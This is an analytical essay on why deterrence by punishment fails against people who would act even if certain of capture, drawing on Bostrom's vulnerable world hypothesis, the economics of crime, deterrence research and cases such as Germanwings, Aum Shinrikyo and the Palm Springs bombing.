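# Why deterrence fails against catastrophic technologies when some actors cannot be punished afterwards

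## The threat of punishment and the people it does not reach

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by giving them reason to expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Governments rely on it at home, where courts send offenders to prison, and abroad, where armies stand ready to respond to an invasion. It often works. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of crime research written for policymakers, Tom Tyler (2024) concluded that the risk of sanctions can, and frequently does, shape what people do.

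The threat of punishment does not deter people who expect to die in the act, who would accept any penalty, or who are sure that the police will never find them. Societies survive such people because one person can usually do only limited damage. Writers on catastrophic technology ask what would happen if that limit disappeared and a single person or small group could kill as many people as a great war, with no way to repair the harm.

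### Three ways to stop a car thief

A thief may leave a parked car alone because he fears prison. This is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening a loss afterwards. He may also leave it alone because it has a steering lock and there is nothing on the seats to steal. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Or he may already be in prison for stealing another car. This is incapacitation, which makes a person physically unable to act, whether or not he wants to.

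In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a review of a book on deterrence theory, Patrick Swan also used the example of a car to explain denial, saying that cameras, anti-theft devices and not leaving valuables inside all send thieves to easier targets. But a camera does not stop anyone from breaking a window. It mostly helps the police find the thief later, so it serves punishment at least as much as denial.

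Strategists draw the same distinction between punishment and denial for states. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study of how the United States can keep other states from attacking its allies, cites Glenn Snyder's 1959 work on it. For a state, denial typically means building up enough force in the threatened place that an attack there would fail, and in its pure form it is hard to tell from defence. Punishment means threatening to harm the attacker in return, even if the attack succeeds. Retaliation does not stop the attack that provokes it, so the threat protects a state only if the attacker expects retaliation and therefore does not attack.

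Incapacitation does not depend on what a person expects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* gives the example of a prisoner in solitary confinement, who may or may not come out persuaded to obey the law but cannot commit most crimes while inside. A prison wall holds people whether or not they fear prison, and a steering lock is no easier to break for a thief who does not mind being arrested. Undeterred people are therefore a problem for the threat of punishment in particular.

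### What the threat needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes legal punishment as taking away things that people value, such as liberty, money and time. The prospect of that loss can change a decision only if the person deciding meets several conditions.

A threat of punishment can deter a person only if he knows about it and believes it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deterrence theories hold that courts must actually punish offenders because an empty threat stops working. But belief depends on the person who receives the threat as well as the one who makes it. Mazarr and colleagues found this to be a dominant theme in about three decades of research on deterrence between states, and they cite Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a leading case of an aggressor that ignored powerful evidence of the risks.

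For a threat of punishment to deter someone, he has to expect that he can be found. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, starts from Cesare Beccaria's eighteenth-century distinction between how certain a punishment is and how severe it is. Most research finds that certainty deters more. Nagin's narrower claim is that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of anything that happens after the arrest.

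Finally, the person threatened must have something to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether a prisoner who has grown used to his cell, or a masochist who enjoys a flogging, is really being punished. Some say neither is, and others say both are, because most people would find the treatment a burden. The dispute hardly matters for deterrence, since a threat gives someone no reason to hold back if he knows in advance that he will not mind the punishment.

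The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* describes deterrence as a theory of choice, in which would-be offenders balance the benefits of a crime against its costs. Critics reply that many offenders act on impulse, without weighing either. The evidence is compatible with both views. In Nagin's summary, which the institute quotes, the effects of threatened sanctions range "from none to seemingly very large".

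When deterrence fails because people don't know the penalty, don't believe it will be imposed, or don't expect to be caught, a government can often fix the problem by publicising the penalty, imposing it consistently and hiring better detectives. It can do much less about a person who has nothing a court could take, or who values the act above everything a court could take. The word "undeterrable" is best kept for such people, whom no available punishment would stop even if capture were certain. A burglar who feels safe because he wears gloves is not undeterrable, since he might well stop if he thought the police would catch him.

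### Easy nukes

The best-known account of what people undeterred by punishment could do to a technological civilization is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in a newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. That is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and why, so far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

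Bostrom then changes one fact by supposing that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Physics does not allow this, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1933.

In the altered history, Szilard sees the danger at once and wants to keep the idea secret. He cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea. With Albert Einstein's help he reaches President Roosevelt, and the government might go as far as banning nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. University departments close, some of the dismissed students and professors guess the reason, and a few of those reveal it to show off. Even if nothing leaks in the United States, scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. The remaining option is to remove the ingredients, but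 no modern society can do without metal, and broken glass would remain on the ground for years after a ban.

Bostrom expects that many cities would then be blown up by "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" or people who merely want to see what would happen. In what he calls the optimistic version, the survivors would abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, while the authorities would execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, pay informants and raid homes. In the pessimistic version, order would collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons, and the fighting might stop only when nobody was left who could build a bomb.

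In Bostrom's story, once bombs have destroyed a few cities, the authorities punish mere possession of bomb materials about as harshly as possible, and they back the penalties with frequent police raids. A death sentence for destroying a city would add little, since some of the people who destroy cities would not care about it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from the story by picturing inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn and cannot put back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (partly harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it is the claim that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities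 that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition is a description of the present world, and it has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for detecting and stopping a harmful act before someone completes it. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
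- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, such as a wish for money, status or comfort, and a few want things that hardly anyone else wants.

"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of the people alive at the time, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well short of human extinction because he thinks people could reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent something much less severe.

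Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The worry predates him, and contributors to the online forum LessWrong trace an early form to a 1945 speech in the House of Lords, in which Bertrand Russell asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. Russell had war between states in mind, but in the easy-nukes story one person with the wrong motives could cause such destruction with only some glass and a battery.

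Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to ...". The definition depends on what people would do if they had the means, so someone can belong to the residual for a lifetime and never harm anyone. It also covers fewer people than the group that destroys the cities in the story. An extortionist, for example, wants to live and spend the money, so a sufficiently certain punishment might stop him.

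In the easy-nukes kind of black ball, which Bostrom labels Type-1, the actions of the residual are enough to make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom also describes technologies that would tempt governments to strike first, and others that would lead millions of ordinary people each to do a little damage, as with a much worse form of global warming. Ordinary incentives drive the harm in those cases. Punishment can still do much to deter the harm in the climate case, because the damage builds up slowly, the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape.

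In a short review of possible countermeasures, Bostrom grants that it makes good sense to deter potential wrongdoers by raising their chance of being caught. But for sufficiently destructive technologies, he argues, the existence of the residual "renders deterrence inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". He then discusses preventive policing backed by very extensive surveillance as a remedy for such technologies.

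### The argument in four premises

The remark about certain capture takes up a single sentence in Bostrom's paper. Written out in steps, the argument behind it needs four premises:

1. Punishment has a maximum. There is a worst thing that a state can do to an offender, and it cannot threaten more than that.
2. Some people would act even if they were certain to suffer the maximum.
3. Some technology puts mass harm within the reach of people like that.
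4. Nobody can undo the harm once it has happened.

If all four premises hold, a society cannot rely on the threat of punishment to protect it from this kind of harm, however good its police are at solving crimes. Premises 1 and 2 do not depend on technology and could have been true in any century. Murder, for example, continues in every country that punishes it. Under premise 3, the small number of crimes that continue despite punishment could include a catastrophe. Under premise 4, the society could not repair some of the damage and carry on, as it usually can after a crime it failed to prevent.

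People can dispute each premise. Against premise 1, some strategists would also threaten the supporters and states around the attacker, so that a person who does not fear for himself may still have something to lose.

On premise 2, a reply to Bostrom by the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization. This assumes that a society can change how many people belong to that group.

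Premise 3 is a claim about what nature and engineering allow. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this claim about present technology in an essay reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warning that AI could make it much easier for disturbed individuals to kill many people. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) sets out a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously. He treats the two views as the ends of a range.

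Premise 4 can be challenged on how much harm is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how failures involving AI might spread through the systems that societies depend on, separates the claim that a failure can spread from the much stronger claim that humanity could never recover from it. Long disruption alone does not show that the harm is permanent. Deaths are permanent even if civilization recovers, so the challenge depends largely on whether the permanent harm is the loss of many lives or the loss of civilization itself.

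## How the threat of punishment works and where it reaches its limit

It is easiest to examine the claims that punishment has a maximum, and that some people would act in spite of it, using economists' model of crime. Jeremy Bentham analysed deterrence at length in 1789, but economists then mostly neglected the subject until the late 1960s, according to *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998). *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, revived it.

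Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of the same time and resources. On this view, some people become criminals because they have more to gain or less to lose from crime, not because their basic motives differ from other people's. Becker hoped this would make special theories of criminal character unnecessary. He also denied that his approach requires people to have perfect knowledge or to calculate very quickly.

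### The decision rule

Take a man who is thinking of stealing a car. Let G be what the car is worth to him, p the chance that the police catch him and a court punishes him, and S the loss that the punishment would bring. If he gets away with it, he is better off by G. If he doesn't, he ends up with G − S. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives his expected result:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − S) = G − p × S

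Leaving the car alone gives him zero, so he steals it when G is greater than p × S. (If the police take the car back, its value counts as part of S.)

Becker expressed the cost of prison in money by adding the earnings a prisoner gives up to the value he places on his lost freedom and comforts. Suppose a car is worth $2,000 to a thief, and he would count the usual prison sentence as a $10,000 loss.

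| Chance of punishment (p) | Loss if punished (S) | p × S | Does he steal the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 30% | $10,000 | $3,000 | No |
| 10% | $15,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
| 10% | $30,000 | $3,000 | No |

With the usual sentence, the tipping point is a 20 per cent chance of punishment, because 20 per cent of $10,000 is $2,000, which is what the car is worth to him. American thieves often face a lower risk than that. Arnold Ventures' *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a January 2026 brief from a philanthropy that funds research on crime, gives a national clearance rate (roughly, the share of crimes that the police solve) of 59 per cent for homicide and often under 15 per cent for property crimes.

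The p in the rule is the chance as the thief sees it, which may be far from the true chance. Tyler describes research from 1982 on a publicity campaign about a crackdown on drunk driving. The campaign reduced drunk driving until drivers realised that the police were still unlikely to stop them, and the rate then returned to its earlier level.

### How large a fine should be

By the same arithmetic, the optimal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, a standard formula that goes back to Bentham. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it 25 per cent of the time, so the fine should be $4,000. Someone considering the act would then pay $1,000 on average, so he goes ahead only if he gains more than the victims lose.

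The authorities could get the same effect with fewer inspectors. If they raised the fine to $10,000 and let the chance of detection fall to 10 per cent, the average payment would still be $1,000. They could keep raising the fine and cutting inspections, saving money at every step, until the fine took everything the offender owned. Becker thought that a similar temptation explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished those few severely.

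The formula allows some harmful acts by design. This is reasonable for a factory whose waste would cost more to remove than it would cause in damage, but it is a strange way to think about murder. In his 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) accept that a society that gives such gains no weight would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

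With mass killing, then, a government wants p × S to exceed G for every possible attacker, and it has no use for a fine that matches the harm. It could not collect one anyway. An attack that did $1 billion of damage, with a 25 per cent chance of detection, would call for a fine of $4 billion. (Companies that cannot pay for the accidents they cause raise a related problem.)

### When capture is certain

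Becker remarked that if deterrence were the only aim, a government could raise the probability of conviction close to 1, set the punishment above the gain, and so reduce offences "almost at will". He objected to the expense of the police, courts and prisons. But for some people, no punishment available to the government is bad enough to outweigh what they gain from the crime, and more spending would not change that.

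Polinsky and Shavell's model limits how severe a punishment can be. A fine cannot exceed a person's wealth, and a prison sentence cannot last longer than his life. They mention the death penalty as the extreme nonmonetary punishment. When enforcement is certain, a person in the model offends if his gain is greater than the fine or what he would suffer in prison.

The probability of capture, p, cannot exceed 1, and the punishment, S, cannot exceed everything the person has to lose. So p × S can never be larger than the largest possible S. If the person's gain from the act, G, is larger than that maximum, he cannot be deterred, even if he is certain he will be caught and faces the worst possible punishment.

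What counts as the worst varies from person to person, so examples help. Let 100 stand for what the thief would lose if he spent the rest of his life in prison.

The stolen car is worth perhaps 1 to him on this scale. If he is sure that the police will catch him, a sentence that he counts as a loss of 2 is enough to deter him, and life imprisonment is far more than enough. Even if he saw only a 5 per cent chance of a life sentence, his expected loss would be 5, and he would leave the car alone. Nearly all criminal law deals with people in roughly his position, where the government can threaten much more punishment than it needs to deter them.

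A committed ideologue might believe that killing a great many people will bring about a just world. He may value his freedom as much as the thief does, so the largest possible S is again 100, but he values the result at 150. Even if he is sure to be imprisoned for life, he comes out 50 ahead by his own reckoning, so he acts. If he sees a trial as a platform for his cause, or execution as martyrdom, S is even smaller.

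The threat of punishment could still help stop the ideologue if he doubted that his attack would succeed. If he gave it only an even chance, his expected gain would fall from 150 to 75, and a certain life sentence would outweigh it. Deterrence by denial can therefore make deterrence by punishment effective again, but only if it makes success look doubtful enough. Someone who values the result at 1,000 would still go ahead at even odds.

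A person who wants to die may need only a grudge worth 5 to him as a motive, if he has nothing to lose. If he expects to die during the attack, S is zero, even if the police are certain to identify his body. If he expects to be taken alive, the threat of execution may not deter him, but decades in a cell might, because they would keep him from the death he wanted. Certain capture can therefore deter him only if he expects to be captured alive.

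These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones in advance or infer them from an attack afterwards. Someone who kills and goes to prison for life may have valued the killing above his freedom, or he may have thought he would get away with it.

### Vast harm and ordinary motives

Polinsky and Shavell use the harm to victims to work out what fine the government should set, but a person deciding whether to offend compares only his own gain with his own loss. A huge number of deaths therefore does not by itself stop the threat of punishment from working.

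The threat of punishment can deter a crime even when the offender could never repay the damage, because he only has to expect to lose more than he would gain. Suppose an extortionist has the means to destroy a city and wants $10 million, and he would count life in prison as a loss of $50 million. If he is certain that the police will catch him, the scheme leaves him $40 million worse off, so he drops it, though the damage to the city might have run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

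If he sees just a 10 per cent chance of capture, his expected loss is $5 million, and the scheme is worth trying. But a government can change that by raising p, and Stigler thought it could raise p a long way when it cared enough. He pointed to the hunts for the English train robbers and for the assassin of Martin Luther King as signs that few crimes "of sane men" could escape a sufficiently determined search. Such searches are very expensive, so governments reserve them for the gravest crimes, which would certainly include the destruction of a city.

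Stigler noted that a criminal's risk of detection builds up with repetition. If each burglary carries a 10 per cent chance of capture, a burglar who commits ten has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This gives criminals a reason to attempt a few very large crimes instead of many small ones, and it favours an attacker who needs to act only once.

### Nothing more to lose

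People often choose between a bad act and a worse one, not just between committing a crime and doing nothing. A heavier penalty for the worse act discourages them from going that far, an effect economists call marginal deterrence. Stigler wrote that if the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, it gives an attacker no reason to stop at assault. Similarly, a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

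Under the decision rule, an offender choosing between a lesser and a greater crime weighs the extra gain from the greater crime against the extra expected punishment. That extra punishment is p × S for the greater crime minus p × S for the lesser one. If both crimes carry the same maximum penalty and the same chance of capture, the difference is zero, and any extra gain is enough for him to choose the greater crime.

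There are two ways to make the worse crime carry a greater expected punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, discuss a kidnapper who is deciding whether to kill his victim. A legislature can make the sentence for kidnapping lighter than the one for murder. But they point out that, to leave room for heavier penalties at the top, the law may have to punish lesser crimes so lightly that it no longer deters them. Alternatively, the police can put more effort into finding kidnappers who kill. If a kidnapper sees a 60 per cent chance of capture when he frees the victim and a 90 per cent chance when he kills, then even if both crimes carry the same sentence S, killing raises his expected punishment by 30 per cent of S.

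More policing cannot deter someone who is sure he will be caught whether or not he commits another crime, because the crime does not raise his chance of capture. A man who has already murdered someone is in this position if his country imposes its heaviest sentence for a single murder and he expects to serve it. Killing a second person, or ten thousand, would add nothing to his punishment, though the threat of punishment might have deterred him before the first murder.

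The problem also arises in Bostrom's easy-nukes story, where the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing the materials for a bomb. That might deter many people from collecting them. But anyone who already has them faces death whether he uses them or not, so such a severe penalty for preparing an attack gives him no added reason not to carry it out.

### The evidence on certainty and severity

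In the simple rule, doubling the probability of punishment, p, has the same effect as doubling its severity, S. Real offenders do not seem to respond equally to the two. Nagin concludes from two bodies of research, one on sentences and one on police, that the certainty of apprehension deters better than the severity of punishment.

The effect of longer sentences on crime is hard to measure because places with more crime may also punish it more heavily. To avoid this problem, Lee and McCrary (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, compared offending just before and after people's eighteenth birthdays in Florida. Offenders who have just turned 18 go to adult courts, which punish much more heavily than juvenile ones, but little else about them has changed since the week before. If heavier punishment strongly deterred young people, felony arrests should drop abruptly at 18. Using individual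 arrest records, Lee and McCrary estimated a fall of only 2 per cent in the log-odds of offending (a statistical measure of how likely a person is to offend), and their margin of error ruled out a fall of 11 per cent or more. Using a version of Becker's model fitted to the data, they concluded that sentences 10 per cent longer would reduce offending among the young by about 1.3 per cent at most.

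A survey analysis by Randi Hjalmarsson, which Nagin also reviews, found that young men notice that the law changes at 18. On reaching the age of majority in their state, they raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Severity did have some effect in California, where a "three strikes" law threatened people with 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of an offence that did not count as a strike. The groups were similar in age, race and time already spent in prison. Arrests were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes. Nagin accepts the result, but adds that by Helland and Tabarrok's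 estimate, the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

The best evidence on how police affect crime comes from changes in police numbers that had nothing to do with local crime. Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, studied Washington, D.C., where more officers went on the streets whenever the federal government raised its terrorism alert level, which rose and fell four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Around the National Mall, crime fell by about three offences a day, or 15 per cent, during the high alerts, according to Florida State University's *More cops on beat reduce crime on street, FSU study shows*. Draca, Machin and Witt (2008), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, found that after the London bombings of July 2005, police deployment in the central boroughs rose by over 30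 per cent for six weeks, and crime there fell significantly compared with outer London.

A randomised experiment in Minneapolis supports the same conclusion. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some of the city's worst addresses and street corners and left patrols at others unchanged. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent where patrols increased.

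Becker explained why certainty deters more than severity by proposing that offenders like risk, and so prefer a small chance of a long sentence to a large chance of a short one. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of the brutality and the stigma, and that people care less about years far in the future. Twenty years would then seem much less than twice as bad as ten, so lengthening a sentence would add little to S. Nagin points to the consequences of arrest outside the courts, such as the disapproval of family and friends or the loss of a job, which can follow whatever the sentence.

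Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that researchers usually study certainty on its own, though every real punishment also has some severity and speed. A longer sentence may have a tiny effect where the police rarely catch anyone and a much larger one where they usually do. The decision rule implies the same pattern because it multiplies p by S. Adding $10,000 to S raises the expected loss by $1,000 when p is 10 per cent and by $9,000 when p is 90 per cent. In an early 2026 essay for the American Society of Criminology's newsletter, Mears and Stafford went further and wrote that little is known about how far, or under what conditions, legal sanctions deter crime.

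That seems too pessimistic about the police studies, several of which were well designed and agree with one another, but it is a fair warning about severity. A finding that longer sentences did little to deter Florida's teenagers, who were not certain to be caught, does not show that such sentences would do little if capture were certain.

There is almost no evidence on whether the most severe punishment, the death penalty, deters murder. Tyler treats decades of failure to find a deterrent effect as strong evidence against one. The US National Academy of Sciences, as quoted by the National Institute of Justice, drew the weaker conclusion that the research is "uninformative" about whether executions raise homicide rates, lower them or have no effect. The academy's reading is safer, and it means that nobody knows whether the threat of execution deters any murderers whom the threat of life imprisonment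 would not.

### Whether the findings extend to mass murder

The people in these studies are mostly car thieves, burglars, street robbers and young men with arrest records. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a 2026 review, covers programmes aimed at gangs, drug markets and repeat offenders, in which the police single out known offenders for warnings and close attention. The review concluded that these programmes can reduce crime, but called for more research on how they do so. None of this research deals with people who are planning a mass killing, because there are far too few of them for studies of this kind.

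Ordinary murder might seem the closest comparison, and the evidence on deterring it is mixed. In *One Possible Cure for the Common Criminal*, an article about the Washington study, Tabarrok said that thefts of and from cars fell by 40 per cent during the high alerts, while the number of murders did not change. Arnold Ventures, however, claims that hiring police prevents violent crime, particularly homicide, and cites several studies. These findings can be reconciled, because murders are so much rarer than car thefts that a study of one city over sixteen months could easily miss a modest effect.

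Nagin distinguishes between police officers who catch people after a crime and those whose visible presence prevents one, whom he calls sentinels. He considers sentinels the main source of police deterrence. There is little evidence that better investigations or faster responses to calls have much effect. He gives the example of Denmark in September 1944, when German soldiers arrested the entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on police presence in the streets, changed less.

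A thief who sees an officer beside a parked car expects to fail as well as to go to prison, so part of the effect these studies attribute to the certainty of punishment may be deterrence by denial. The studies are therefore a poor guide to how well the fear of later arrest could deter someone. Someone who prepares an attack in private, and can choose where and when to carry it out, may also never encounter an officer on guard.

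Deterrence also depends on motive. Tyler concludes that it works for crimes people commit for money, such as burglary, but not for crimes that express an emotion or that people commit in the heat of the moment. He calls the research on terrorism underdeveloped, but he reads it as showing that terrorists are usually neither driven nor held back by weighing losses against gains. If he is right, the finding about the certainty of punishment applies much better to extortionists than to ideologues.

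More data on murderers would not settle the matter, because the studies measure how much crime falls when p rises from one intermediate value to another. Some of the remaining crimes are committed by people who still expect to escape and some by people who would act even if they were certain to be caught, and the totals do not separate the two groups.

Some American probation programmes come closer to a test, because they make detection nearly certain. Hahn (2025), in *Certainty as a foundation for justice*, describes Hawaii's HOPE programme, which frequently tests probationers with a history of drug abuse and punishes every failed test immediately but mildly. Most of them comply or fail only once. South Dakota has drunk drivers take a breath test twice a day and briefly jails anyone who fails, and the large majority cut down their drinking and driving. Hahn values such programmes partly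 because they identify people who need treatment or confinement, since these are the ones who keep failing. But repeated failure does not prove that someone is undeterrable in the strict sense, because the penalties were small, nobody was threatened with losing everything, and many of those who kept failing may have been addicted.

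## People whom certain capture does not stop

Even certain capture does not stop an attacker who expects to die, or one who values the result above his freedom and his life. Some people, such as those in some delusional states, may not compare gains with losses at all, and the decision rule would not describe them.

Real attackers often fit more than one of these descriptions, and it can be hard to tell which explains why the threat of punishment did not deter them.

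### The Germanwings co-pilot

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, alone in the cockpit, flew his Airbus A320 into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing himself, the other five crew members and all 144 passengers. In its final report, the BEA, the French air accident investigation office, attributed the crash to his "deliberate and planned action", according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentional Acts*.

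He could hardly have hoped to stay anonymous, since investigators were bound to ask who was at the controls. But no court could punish him afterwards, so S was zero.

A few months before the crash, the Germanwings co-pilot apparently still cared about penalties. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* records that he had a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and that his medical certificate afterwards carried a waiver that would lapse if the depression came back. In December 2014 he began to show symptoms that could fit a psychotic depressive episode, according to Gulf Times' report on the investigation, *Doctor urged psychiatric hospital for Germanwings pilot before crash*. He saw several doctors but hid the illness from his employer, and prosecutors thought he may have feared losing his job. If they were right, the threat to his career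 led him to conceal the illness that made him dangerous.

People can therefore become undeterrable for a time. Fewer people are in that state on any one day than will be in it at some point in their lives.

He planned the act and kept his illness secret, which suggests that he understood what would follow. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis days before the crash, so perhaps he was not weighing consequences at all, but he fits best among those who expect to die.

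However, he does not clearly belong to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The investigators described a suicide, and nothing in their published findings suggests that he wanted to kill as many people as possible, let alone destroy civilization. A person can be undeterrable without wanting a catastrophe, and the passengers died because he chose a method that killed them too.

Many mass killers die in their attacks. The FBI studied 160 "active shooter" incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2013, in which someone was trying to kill people in a populated place, and found that the shooter committed suicide in 64 (40 per cent). This count leaves out shooters whom the police shot, some of whom may have wanted to die. Some of the 64 may have hoped to escape and killed themselves only when the police closed in.

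The 40 per cent is a share of attackers, so it does not show that such people are common. The FBI's list leaves out anyone who considered a shooting and held back for fear of prison. Because the threat of punishment deters people who fear it, people who don't fear it will make up an unusually high share of attackers, even if they are very rare in the population.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that valued its goal above any penalty. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) describe how its leader, Shoko Asahara, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that Aum had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The cult turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing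 earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

In a shorter version for a general audience, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the two researchers say that Aum hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

For Asahara, then, G was the salvation of the world with himself at its head, which is about as large as a gain can be. But he also expected to survive. If he thought the war would destroy the Japanese state, he had no reason to fear its courts, and his p may have been close to zero. The attack therefore doesn't show whether he would have gone ahead if he had been certain of arrest and execution. He probably did value the outcome above any penalty, but the evidence is less clear than the cult's reputation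 suggests.

His followers fit this category less clearly. The men who released the sarin got off the trains and fled, so they evidently preferred not to be caught. Some might have refused if they had been sure of arrest.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The clinic's stored embryos survived. The FBI called the bombing an act of terrorism and said he had deliberately targeted the clinic and held nihilistic ideas.

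In writings and a recording that investigators linked to him, he said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had obtained his consent before bringing him into the world. He was an antinatalist, someone who thinks it wrong to have children, and he called himself a "pro-mortalist", meaning he thought it better for living things to die soon because death ends their suffering.

Someone who sincerely holds that view has little reason to fear execution and sees a benefit in other people's deaths. Bartkus therefore had both a low S and a high G. A long prison sentence might have frightened him more if he had expected to survive the blast.

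He attacked a single building. His beliefs, taken literally, would justify killing everyone, but that does not mean he would have done so if he could. People often hold general principles that they would not act on in full.

### People who do not weigh consequences

A Japan Air Lines captain is a clearer example than any of these three attackers of someone who could not weigh consequences. On 9 February 1982, he deliberately put his aircraft into a dive just before landing in Tokyo, and the crash killed 24 people. He survived, and he did not go to prison because he was severely mentally ill.

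Bentham listed insanity among the conditions that make threats of punishment pointless, but many people with delusions do respond to threats. A man who believes that God has ordered him to destroy a city may plan for months and carefully avoid the police. His belief is false, but given that belief, his choice follows the decision rule. He values obedience more than his life, so he resembles a committed ideologue. The rule fails only for someone whose illness keeps him from connecting the act with its consequences for him.

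Such a person would usually struggle to complete a long technical project. He therefore accounts for little of the danger while mass killing is difficult, but would account for more if it became as easy as in the easy-nukes story. The Japanese captain did not need to complete such a project, because his job had already put him at the controls of an airliner.

### Beliefs that could justify killing everyone

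A lone attacker can have any motive, however private, but a group needs one that its members can share. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore looked for ideologies that could lead a group to seek the end of humanity or a global collapse of civilization, and identified three as the most plausible.

*Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that the present world is corrupt and that destroying it will bring about a better one. Aum held a version of this belief, which also occurs at the extremes of most major religions and among some groups that expect salvation from extraterrestrials. Most believers are not dangerous, because they expect God or some other outside force to destroy the world and only prepare for it. The dangerous ones think they have to start the destruction themselves. Many expect a chosen few to survive, though others accept the end of all physical life and trust that something immortal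 will remain.

*Extreme environmentalism*, in Kallenborn and Ackerman's sense, holds that humanity or its civilization must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer". The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself "without hesitating" if he could press a button that would cause millions of people to die. Others in this tradition do not seek human extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American Unabomber, who killed people with parcel bombs, wanted to destroy industrial civilization but not the human species.

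*Strong negative utilitarianism* starts from the moral view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to this view by imagining a "benevolent world-exploder" who painlessly ends all suffering by ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no violent group or individual had yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform, but the Palm Springs bomber came close to doing so in 2025.

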